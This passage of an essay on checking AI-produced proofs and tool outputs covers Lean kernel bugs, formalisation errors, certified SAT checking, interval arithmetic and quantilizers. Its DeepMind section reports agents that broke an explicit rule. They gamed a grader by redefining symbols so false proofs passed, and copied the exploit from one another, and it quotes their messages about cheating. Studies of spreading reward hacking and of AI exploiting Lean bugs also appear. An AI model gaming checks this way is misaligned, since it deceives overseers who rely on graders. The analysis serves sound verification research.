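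Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it lacked an unrelated one. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean's kernel. The false proof passed both checkers because the old version of nanoda accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for these definitions was adapted from that kernel. The number of checkers therefore matters less than whether they make the same mistakes, as with the AI judges in Iyengar's experiments.

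Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model that helped him had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Breitner suggested instead that AI models had recently become good enough to find such bugs. If the model had seen the report, it could have fitted the proof to a known weakness. If not, Kumar and the model must have found a way past the second checker without that help.

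In either case, no search came across this error by chance. According to the LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar found the kernel bug and used the disproof playfully to publicise his company, which uses a different proof checker. Lean's front end, which processes the author's code, rejects the malformed definition, so an author had to write a program that sent it straight to the kernel. An agent that wrote only ordinary definitions and proofs could not have triggered the bug, however many it submitted.

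Some people proposed restricting programs of this kind. De Moura objects that an attacker could still bypass the front end by writing Lean's compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory. The kernel has to be reliable even in the worst case, rejecting bad definitions wherever they come from.

### More bugs, and a dispute over second checkers

After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean team search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. They found several more programming mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught, and the team fixed them all.

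That result answers part of a criticism from Lawrence Paulson, who works on proof checkers. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 30 July 2026) says that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that had passed through a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. De Moura's report on the later bugs, published two days afterwards, gives examples of errors that a second checker does detect. How much protection a second checker adds depends on how often both checkers fail together, which is worked out in "Discounting winners, searching less and adding a second tool".

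Paulson's other argument still holds. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated definitions, and each one is another place for a bug. Other systems, such as HOL Light, start from a few basic principles and construct these definitions outside the kernel. This takes much more work, but a mistake in the construction cannot make the kernel accept a contradiction.

An AI agent might also look for a kernel bug on its own initiative. Rute (2025) raised this possibility on a Lean discussion forum in December, but noted that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks. Max and Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong post, have bet $256 on a related question. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that experienced users examine for at least 48 hours before anyone discovers it is flawed. The proof must also pass Comparator, a program that checks it against a trusted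 statement.

Max expects this because AI companies reward models for producing proofs that Lean accepts, and such training has often produced models that cheat. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would notice. An exploit usually needs unusual code, and Lean users can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways. For example, writing out the malformed Collatz definition as ordinary source code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

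So far the evidence favours Thomas. On 3 December 2026, Breitner wrote that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. Max points out that outsiders don't know whether OpenAI found all its bugs deliberately or came across some when a model cheated in training. De Moura describes a cybersecurity system helping his team, which suggests a deliberate search, but he does not say how each bug was found.

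### A hundred agents and a weak grader

Agents have exploited the software around a proof checker without anyone asking them to. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents running on its Gemini 3.1 Pro model 71 conjectures written in Lean, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved problems. The agents could post on a public board, message each other and read a shared library of accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it and give no credit.

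*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agents correctly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. One of them then discovered a weakness in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had submitted false solutions to the other 34. Anyone watching could have noticed the problem from the acceptance rate, which rose from about one every 90 seconds to one every 48 seconds even though the remaining problems included conjectures that nobody had ever proved.

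The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that an agent called prover-theta discovered the exploit after running into a legitimate problem. The grader had misread the agent's complicated answer, and the agent found a way to submit it in a different form. It then noticed that the grader blocked only a few Lean commands. An agent could still change what the symbols in a conjecture meant, making the conjecture trivially true without changing its text. Lean's kernel correctly accepted the resulting proofs. The error was in the grader, which relied on the text and so treated the altered conjecture as the original.

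Prover-theta saved the method in its notes as a breakthrough for future runs. The platform automatically copied each accepted solution into the shared library, where other agents learned how the false proofs worked. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the weakness |
| Converts | 5% | Refused or hesitated at first, then used it |
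| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and warned others, reported it or protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs until no problems were left |

The agents' own messages show that they knew the proofs were false when they exploited the weakness. One convert wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" Another decided that the warning was a bluff after seeing false proofs earn credit. The whistleblowers had the same information but chose differently. One of them, prover-rho, built a test that confirmed the weakness, then reported it and left the experiment without exploiting the weakness.

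Search pressure explains little of what happened, because once one agent had found the weakness, the others only had to copy an accepted solution. The rules of the experiment probably made the cheating worse, since the first accepted solution to a problem closed it to everyone else. Honest agents lost problems they were still working on, and some that later cheated gave this as a reason. The agents that reported the problem could not remove false proofs, and nobody was reading the feedback channel they used.

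If only the 62 percent did not know, then 14 of the 38 agents who did know cheated, or 37 percent. The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, but gives no rates for them. Copying was more common in Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still did. The two studies' rates are not directly comparable, because Vaid's agents had learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, while DeepMind's had an explicit rule against cheating. But Vaid's results suggest that a platform should remove a false proof from its shared library, not just label it as rejected.

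The DeepMind researchers argue that the problem goes beyond a faulty grader, because agents can look for new weaknesses faster than people can repair them. But a good repair for this weakness already existed. Comparator checks what a statement means after Lean has expanded all its notation, so it should have detected that the agents had changed the conjectures.

Bugs in Lean's code outside the kernel can also produce a misleading result. The security company Trail of Bits published a short, nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean displayed as checked. Its report, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), traces this to a fault in how Lean handled text, present in every stable version up to 4.33.1. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of reviewing code. As in the Collatz case, people then built the false proof on purpose.

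### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A kernel and its wrapper can both work correctly while the formal statement is wrong. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean using its type of natural numbers, without noticing that the type includes zero. The formal statement would then be false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

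This mistake would do little harm because Lean would not accept any proof of the statement. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to write statistical learning theory in Lean, reports several failures of this kind. Three wrong statements survived repeated review by an AI agent, which kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger changes to the proofs. People eventually found counterexamples. The project recommends rechecking a statement when an agent can't complete its proof.

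A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove gives no such warning. If an agent writes several formal versions of a hard conjecture and keeps the one it can prove, it will tend to keep a version that is too weak. This is blind selection of an upward error, even though the kernel checks each version's proof correctly.

In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately altered Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as an example. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. The altered statement used such a subtraction in place of an exact equation, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied it for every even number from 6 upwards, although they add up only to 6. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, and a seventh would have too, because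 it was a valid proof of the altered statement.

Similar errors happen by accident. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) describes a session in which an AI model worked on a method for multiplying large numbers. Lean treated the exponent in 12^(1/7) as whole-number division, which gives 0, so the expression evaluated to 1 instead of about 1.43. The model also produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted but that brought the main target no closer to a proof.

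The same paper audits ten projects in a campaign to find faster multiplication methods. The campaign's website listed five as proved. Three of these established the full claim, while the other two covered only fixed numerical cases. One person judged how well the statements matched, and all ten projects belonged to one campaign, so the audit does not give a general error rate.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 provides a larger sample. The Xena Project post estimates that in about 38 of the 290 cases with Lean code, or 13 percent, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one case, the paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. Readers who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code verified its main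 theorem.

Checking a statement can take a long time. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups on the list. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against a mistake that would make the theorem false, such as a missing group, but weaker evidence against one that would make the theorem easier to prove.

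AI systems can help compare statements, but they sometimes accept unfaithful formalisations and reject faithful ones. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a study in which 17.9 percent of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged faithfully formalised were too weak. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistakes but recognised only 52.4 percent of the faithful formalisations.

### When the written proof is different

Even a correct formal statement with a valid proof doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean proof, and Lean accepted it. This showed that the theorem was true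 but hid the mistake in the written proof.

OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version of its proof that some solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, blow up in finite time. The researchers found larger differences between these two versions. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. The Lean result is therefore weaker, but it is strong enough for the Lean proof of the main theorem.

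Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They are concerned that Lean has not checked the individual steps of the written proof, though they do not claim that the proof is wrong. A mathematician could rely on Lean for the main theorem but would need to check the four-derivative estimate separately before using it in another problem. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical text, because resolving its ambiguities can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. People can still check the meaning of particular statements, especially short ones.

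### What the checks on the Riemann proof covered

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Lean users began checking the proof at once and certified it as correct a day later. The certification, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), covers four points.

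1. **The statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. **The proof is of that statement.** Volunteers put the hypothesis in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
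4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including Lean's own kernel and others written by different people in different programming languages.

The expert review of the statement mattered most for ruling out a proof of the wrong theorem. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is only a few lines long and states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at negative even numbers. It predates the proof. Claude could not have gained by choosing a more convenient version, because comparing it with Mathlib's would have exposed the difference.

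Compiling the code would have been weaker evidence by itself, since Alpöge's project used Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the fault that Trail of Bits found. Exporting the proof avoided that problem. The exported file contains definitions and proof steps but no programs that could interfere with the checkers, which also protected the checks from any malicious code in the original 17 million lines.

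The mathematician Andrew Sutherland published a detailed record of the tests, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), while they were still running. Sutherland reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the full proof in 28 minutes. Lean4lean accepted every file, though five needed a higher step limit. Two older checkers neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they did not support one of its definitions.

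A newer checker, con-leche, checked about 1.5 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes. Breitner created it after the summer's kernel bugs, and had started work on a safer checker two days after Gopinathan's report. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. These proofs provide a worst-case guarantee, which a record of past successes cannot.

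## Proved ways to check or correct a tool's answers

Few tools come with a worst-case guarantee like con-leche's, but an agent can sometimes get one for a tool that lacks one by asking it random questions, testing each answer, or requiring evidence with each answer.

### Correcting a tool with random queries

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to get reliable answers from a program that is right on most but not all inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains the method. The simplest case is a linear function, where f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for all x and r.

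Suppose a program multiplies a number from 0 to 999 by 37 and keeps only the last three digits of the result. This function is linear if every sum and difference also keeps only its last three digits. The program is wrong on ten of the 1,000 inputs. One of them is 250, for which it returns 999 when the right answer is 250. An agent can still get the right answer:

1. It picks a random r from 0 to 999, say 613.
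2. It asks the program for the results at 250 + 613 = 863 and at 613, and gets 931 and 681.
3. It subtracts 681 from 931, which gives 250.

For any x, both r and x + r are equally likely to be any of the 1,000 inputs. Each query therefore fails 1 percent of the time, even when the search has landed on one of the ten bad inputs, so a trial with two queries is wrong at most 2 percent of the time. The agent repeats the trial with a new r each time and takes the majority answer. With 11 trials, the majority is wrong only if at least six are, which happens at most about 3 times in 100 million.

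The risk that a corrected answer is still wrong is negligible for one question but not for a large search. If an agent asks a million questions and corrects each answer with 11 trials, the chance that at least one corrected answer is wrong can be as high as 2.7 percent.

| Trials per question | Chance that one corrected answer is wrong | At least one wrong answer in a million questions | At least one wrong answer in a billion questions |
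|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50 | almost certain | almost certain |
| 5 | 1 in 13,000 | almost certain | almost certain |
| 11 | 1 in 37 million | 2.7% | almost certain |
| 17 | 1 in 93 billion | 0.001% | 1.1% |

The number of trials has to grow with the size of the search, but only slowly. With six more trials, a search can be a thousand times as large without raising the risk. Warmbrand shows that, in general, the number of trials grows with the logarithm of 1/β, where β is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer to one question.

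The guarantee also holds for adaptive search if the agent draws a new r for every trial. A linear sketch lacks this guarantee under adaptive search because its random weights stay fixed.

### Which tools allow correction

To use this method, the agent needs to know that the program is right on most of the inputs in its whole range. A good record on everyday inputs is not enough, because the corrector replaces them with random ones. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's self-tester estimates the error rate without knowing any right answers. It picks random pairs of inputs and checks whether the program's results for each pair add up to its result for their sum. A program that always returned zero would pass this test, so the tester also checks that adding 1 to an input changes the result by the right amount, which is 37 in the example.

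For multiplication with remainders, Warmbrand gives a tester that passes programs with an error rate below 1 in 864 and fails those with a rate above 1 in 16. To limit the chance of a wrong result to one in a million, the tester needs about 53,500 calls to the program by Warmbrand's formulas, but the agent runs the test only once. A program that passes could still be wrong on almost 1 input in 16, so the agent would need more trials per question than the table shows.

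The method works for any function if the agent can easily calculate the function's value at x from its values at random inputs. Examples include multiplying whole numbers, polynomials or matrices, and raising a number to a power and taking the remainder. To multiply x by y, the corrector splits each number at random into two parts and adds the four products of the parts. Each trial calls the program four times, so it can fail up to four times as often as the program. The same corrector works with any program for that function, including a faster one that someone writes later.

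Most simulators don't have this property. No simple formula gives the strength of a bracket from the strengths of random, unrelated brackets, and a simulator may be unreliable on random shapes anyway. Some models are linear in one of their inputs. For example, in the usual model of a stiff structure, the deflection under two loads together is the sum of the deflections under each. An engineer could use this linearity to correct occasional errors in the calculation for one design. But this method would not expose a checkerboard layout that the model overrates under every load, because the false deflections would add up in the same way as true ones.

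### Checking one answer at random

Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed the program checker, which gives weaker help but is available for more functions. Mori and Itoh define it informally in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*. The checker receives an input and may call the program any number of times. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must output "correct" with high probability. If the program's answer to the given input is wrong, the checker must output "incorrect" with high probability. If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, either output is allowed. A checker therefore covers one answer at a time, and does not supply the right answer when it rejects a wrong one.

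A well-known test of matrix multiplication, by Rūsiņš Freivalds, shows how checking can take less work than computing. Take two matrices, written here row by row:

A = (1, 2; 3, 4) and B = (5, 6; 7, 8)

The product of matrices A and B is (19, 22; 43, 50), but a tool returns C = (19, 22; 43, 51). The agent picks a column r of random zeros and ones, computes A(Br), and compares it with Cr. If C is the right product, the two always agree.

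| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | The error passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | The error passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | The agent detects the error |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | The agent detects the error |

If a tool returns a wrong matrix C as the product of A and B, at least half of the possible columns r of 0s and 1s expose the error by making A(Br) differ from Cr, whatever the size of the matrices. Each wrong entry of C is multiplied by one entry of r. Changing that entry of r from 0 to 1, with the others fixed, changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr, so the difference cannot be zero for both columns. All the possible columns can be paired this way, and at least one in each pair exposes the error.

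Each test halves the chance that a wrong product passes. Twenty tests reduce it to less than one in a million, but an agent that checks a million products needs about 40 tests on each to keep the risk for the whole search that low. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 40 tests take about 120 million multiplications, while computing the product the standard way takes a billion. The agent must draw the column r after the tool has answered. If it used the same column for a whole search, the search could find wrong products that pass with that column.

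### Certificates for solvers

Some tools can make their answers easier to check by adding a certificate. The most developed examples are SAT solvers, which decide whether any choice of true and false values for a list of variables meets a set of conditions. Each condition, called a clause, requires at least one of several statements to be true, such as "x or not y". Engineers use SAT solvers to look for faults in chips and software.

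A solver that answers "satisfiable" can give the values it found, and anyone can check them by substituting them into the clauses. An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that no choice of values works, and there may be too many choices to try. *PB'25 competition*, a results page from the Pseudo-Boolean Competition for a related kind of solver, warns that an unsatisfiable answer without a certificate "is not reliable". For such an answer, the organisers check only that no other solver has found a solution.

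To search for safe designs, the bracket planner could describe each design by a formula that is satisfiable if some permitted load breaks the bracket, then keep the designs for which the solver answers "unsatisfiable". The planner can catch a false "satisfiable" by checking the values that come with it. A false "unsatisfiable" is an upward error, because it makes an unsafe design look safe. If one design in 10,000 is safe and the solver wrongly answers "unsatisfiable" for one unsafe design in 100,000, about 9 percent of the designs the planner keeps are unsafe.

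The remedy is a proof log, a list of clauses in which each follows from the earlier ones by a simple step. The last is the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The log has two more lines. Line 5 is the clause "x", with the hint "1, 2". The checker sets x to false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. Line 6 is the empty clause, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and this makes clause 4 false, so no values satisfy all four clauses.

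*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT, a proof-log format with hints that list which clauses the checker should use and in what order. The checker therefore never has to search for them, which was meant to make the final check simple enough to prove correct. Logs in the older DRAT format, which competitions have used for years, leave the hints out. In the paper's method, a fast, unproved program reads the DRAT log and adds the hints, and a certified checker then validates the result against the original formula. A mistake by the fast program can make the agent lose a valid proof, but it cannot make the certified checker accept an invalid one.

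A correct checker rejects every log for a false answer of "unsatisfiable", since no valid proof of one exists. It also rejects the log when a solver reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning, as *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) points out. The planner would then lose a safe design, but would not keep an unsafe one.

Certificates can also show that a solution is the best possible. For example, if costs are whole numbers, a solution that costs 12 and a proof that no solution costs 11 or less together show that 12 is the lowest possible cost.

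### What proof logs cost

Proof logs can be very large and slow to check. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) report in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* that checking takes roughly as long as solving, but that LRAT checking is much faster. The competition gave each solver 5,000 seconds per problem and allowed 45,000 seconds for checking. At the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), where conditions can also be inequalities such as 3x + 2y ≥ 4, the solvers produced more than five terabytes of proofs, of which only 700 gigabytes belonged to finished answers.

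The same competition ran some solvers both with and without logging, which gives a fairly direct measure of the overhead. Each solver had an hour per problem, each proof could be up to 100 gigabytes, and the checker had five hours.

| Solver and type of problem | Solved without logging | Solved with logging | Solved with logging, excluding unproved claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoundingSat, finding any solution | 393 of 492 | 392 | 387 |
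| Exact, finding the best solution | 311 of 585 | 297 | 262 |

By this measure, RoundingSat lost 1.5 percent of its answers and Exact lost 16 percent. The share of answers lost in exchange for a guarantee therefore depends on the solver and the problem. The last column also includes "satisfiable" answers, which need no log.

A solver can avoid storing huge files by sending its log to the checker as it works. *Happy Ending* (2024), which used a SAT solver to prove a theorem in geometry, did this with a verified checker and found little effect on speed. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) describes the first formally verified real-time checker for solvers that run on many processors at once. Running times are less than 20 percent longer than with an unverified real-time checker. The slowdown compared with no checking is less clear. SAtRes (2026), a research group in Karlsruhe, entered its parallel solver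 in that year's SAT competition with and without real-time checking. The checked version did much worse, but it also used a different underlying solver.

### Evidence that solvers need checking

Developers look for solver errors by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020) tested seven mature SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to arithmetic and other kinds of data, and found 29 previously unknown critical bugs. In *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging*, Paxian and Biere (2026) spent 100 hours fuzzing 43 solvers that look for the best solution. Almost all of them failed in some way, including crashes and slowdowns as well as wrong answers.

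A person can sometimes see the errors easily. Philipp asked the widely used solver z3 for a set B that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but z3 returned "unsatisfiable".

Fuzzers are designed to produce unusual inputs, so these counts do not give an error rate for ordinary use. But a search over many designs may also produce unusual inputs, and a good record in testing is weak protection. In *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (2015), the organisers saw no wrong answers from the solver Riss3gExt on test problems with known answers. After the competition, its developer found a bug that had made it label some satisfiable problems unsatisfiable.

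Solver competitions now enforce checking. SAT competitions have required certificates in the tracks for unsatisfiable problems since 2013, according to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*. Under the 2026 rules in *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a single wrong answer or certificate disqualifies a solver. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2025) has a similar rule for wrong answers and disqualified 6 of 67 solver versions, though it did not give the reason in each case.

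A verifier can accept a certificate for a wrong answer. In one of Paxian and Biere's tests, the solver CGSS reported a solution as the best possible, and its verifier accepted the certificate, but another solver then found a better one. So fuzzing remains useful even for solvers that produce certificates. When the organisers of a 2024 competition required entrants to pass a set of Paxian and Biere's failing examples, the average failure rate fell by more than half.

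### Scores with guaranteed bounds

SAT solvers work with true and false values, but most searches compare numerical scores, which rounding can distort. Exact arithmetic avoids rounding. A program can store 1/3 and 1/7 as pairs of whole numbers and add them to get exactly 10/21. But the numbers tend to get longer with each step, which slows the calculation. Quantities such as square roots also usually cannot be written exactly as fractions.

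Interval arithmetic is an alternative that often takes less computation. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. At every step, the computer rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the exact result always lies between them.

At x = 9,007,199,254,740,994, ordinary rounding makes (x + 1) − x equal 2 instead of 1. Interval arithmetic bounds x + 1 by the nearest numbers the computer can store on either side, which end in 994 and 996. Subtracting x gives the interval from 0 to 2. At x = 5, nothing is rounded, so both bounds are 1.

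A search for the highest ordinary score picks the large x, with its false score of 2. If the agent ranks candidates by their lower bounds instead, the large x gets 0 and loses to 5. The winner's exact value is then at least as high as its score, however many candidates the agent compares, whereas under the optimizer's curse the winner's value tends to be lower than its score.

Intervals can also cover every point in a range, not just the points that an evaluator tests. Suppose a design is safe only if t(1 − t) stays below 0.4 for every t from 0 to 0.5. Over that range, 1 − t lies between 0.5 and 1, so the intervals show only that the product lies between 0 and 0.5, which is not tight enough to prove that the design is safe. But if the agent splits the range into five equal pieces, the highest upper bound is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which proves that the design is safe. The AlphaEvolve team's strict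 check for the moving sofa relied on a similar principle.

The main drawback of interval arithmetic is that it can give wide intervals. If x lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. An agent that ranks by lower bounds can therefore pass over a good candidate whose score is hard to bound. The agent can narrow the intervals by splitting ranges further, using more digits or rewriting the formula.

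The guarantee covers the calculation but not the model behind it. For example, interval arithmetic would give tight bounds on the stiffness computed for a checkerboard, but that stiffness would still be false because the error is in the equations, not the rounding.

### The checker is also a tool

An agent that keeps only certified answers could end up selecting the checker's errors instead of the solver's. Philipp found such errors in three existing proof checkers. One of them, drat-trim, reads numbers that start with zero as base 8, so it reads −010 as −8. Suppose a formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, with the 10 written as 010. Under drat-trim's reading, these requirements contradict each other, so it accepts a one-line proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Another checker accepts a final step with no hints.

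Certificates are useful because a checker can be much smaller and simpler than a solver. Solver developers keep adding complicated methods to gain speed, while a checker for hinted logs only has to follow a few fixed rules. People can read such a program closely or prove it correct, and one checker can serve many solvers. Philipp's verified LRAT checker, which AI agents wrote, has 7,677 lines of Rust code, including its proofs. On one processor thread, it checked large logs as fast as the fastest unverified checker.

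*Keel* (2026) compares a verified checker with an unverified one by feeding both about 64 million altered certificates. The verified checker never crashed or misused memory. Fuzzing exposed at least five bugs in the unverified one, and a 180-byte certificate could trigger a fault in the operating system's kernel. The test also covered the proof's assumption that the compiled program behaves on a real computer as the mathematical description of its code predicts.

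A proof that a checker is correct can itself depend on a tool that may be wrong. The Rust checkers were meant to remove the need to trust solvers such as z3, but Philipp proved them correct with Verus, a program that relies on z3. Philipp therefore had z3 produce certificates for all 3,726 answers it gave while verifying the checkers and some example programs. Separate checkers that do not depend on Verus accepted every certificate. The correctness proofs of these separate checkers rely on the kernel of Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. Certifying the answers and checking the last step of Verus's translation took about as long as the original verification.

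Users must still trust the Isabelle kernel, the compilers, the programs that read the input and the hardware. A kernel is itself a checker, and Lean's kernel accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. In one test, Philipp swapped the commands for acceptance and rejection in a verified checker. The altered program still passed verification, and it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Philipp then extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict, but users must still trust the code that prints it.

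A checker also has to receive the right problem. Philipp found that a new solver, Sundance, ignored commands to withdraw earlier conditions. Sundance then produced a valid proof that all the conditions together were contradictory, although the user had withdrawn some of them. The verified LRAT checker correctly accepted this proof because it had received the solver's version of the problem. The remedy was to have the checker read the user's original input, which means the agent must also trust the program that reads it.

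Adding another checker only changes which program has to be trusted without a further proof. That trust has to rest on other grounds, such as careful reading of the code, long use and failed attempts to break the program. These are easier to get for a checker of a few thousand lines that seldom changes than for a large solver that its developers keep rewriting.

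## Discounting winners, searching less and adding a second tool

Most simulators, test suites and AI judges don't produce certificates, and an agent often can't check their answers directly. It can still lower its estimate for the winning option, search less, or consult another tool.

### Discounting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler treat each score as evidence and combine it with a prior, which is what the agent expected of the candidate before scoring it. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the result is

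discounted score = m + V/(V + E) × (score − m)

where m is the average true value of such candidates, V is the variance of their true values and E is the variance of the tool's errors. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, m is 0 and V and E are both 1, so the agent halves every score. The winning score of 4.6 becomes 2.3, which is what the winner is worth on average.

Halving every score doesn't change which candidate the agent picks, only how much the agent expects from it. Discounting can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others, because the noisier scores are discounted more. In the earlier example with five actions worth $10 (noise of $2) and five worth −$20 (noise of $100), the highest estimate usually belonged to a losing action. If the prior has the mean and standard deviation of the ten true values (−$5 and $15), the discount barely changes a reliable estimate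 of $10 but reduces a noisy estimate of $200 to about −$0.50. A losing action would need an estimate above roughly $660 to be chosen, which is almost seven standard deviations of noise above its true value. This discount requires the agent to know which five estimates are noisy.

The agent also has to know V and E. In Smith and Winkler's hierarchical analysis, it can estimate the prior from the whole set of scores. If the scores have a variance of 2 and the errors a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of 1. An agent that assumes the true values vary more than they do will still overestimate its winner. If the true values in the example had a standard deviation of 0.5, not 1, the best of 1,000 scores would average about 3.6. Halving that score would give 1.8, but the winner would be worth only 0.7.

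The discount fails badly if the error model leaves out a rare, large fault. Suppose one candidate in a million gets a false score, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 and unrelated to the candidate's quality. The table compares an agent that allows only for ordinary noise with one that also allows for this fault.

| Score | Discounted for ordinary noise | Discounted for noise and the rare fault |
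|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 7.5 | under 0.001 |

The first agent prefers a candidate that scores 15 to one that scores 7. The second prefers the 7, because ordinary noise almost never produces a 15, so the fault is a far better explanation. The second agent must have considered that the fault might exist, but it needs only a rough estimate of how often the fault occurs. If the fault's frequency is one in a million, scores above about 7.9 are more likely to be false than real. At one in a billion, the threshold rises only to 9.5. The method still cannot pick out a false score of 5, which looks like any other good result.

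A related approach, pessimistic selection, lowers a candidate's score when that score is uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves bounds that favour it over taking the top score, in a simplified model with normally distributed candidates. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), taking the top score lowered accuracy in large searches on three sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions. A rule that accounts for the tail of the scores did better than both that method and a more cautious one. The tools in this trial were learned scorers, which make far more errors than a good calculator, so the results are weak evidence about faults as rare as one in a million.

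### Choosing at random from the best

An agent can also reduce its search pressure. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed for this purpose. A quantilizer takes candidates from a base distribution, such as the designs human engineers would draw, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

The bound on its risk takes three steps:

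1. Let D(a) be the probability of drawing candidate a from the base distribution. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so restricting the choice to it multiplies the probability of each candidate there by 1/q. Every other candidate's probability falls to zero.
2. The quantilizer therefore picks any given candidate with probability at most D(a)/q.
3. Add this up over all the candidates with false scores. Their total probability in the base distribution is e, so the quantilizer picks one of them with probability at most e/q.

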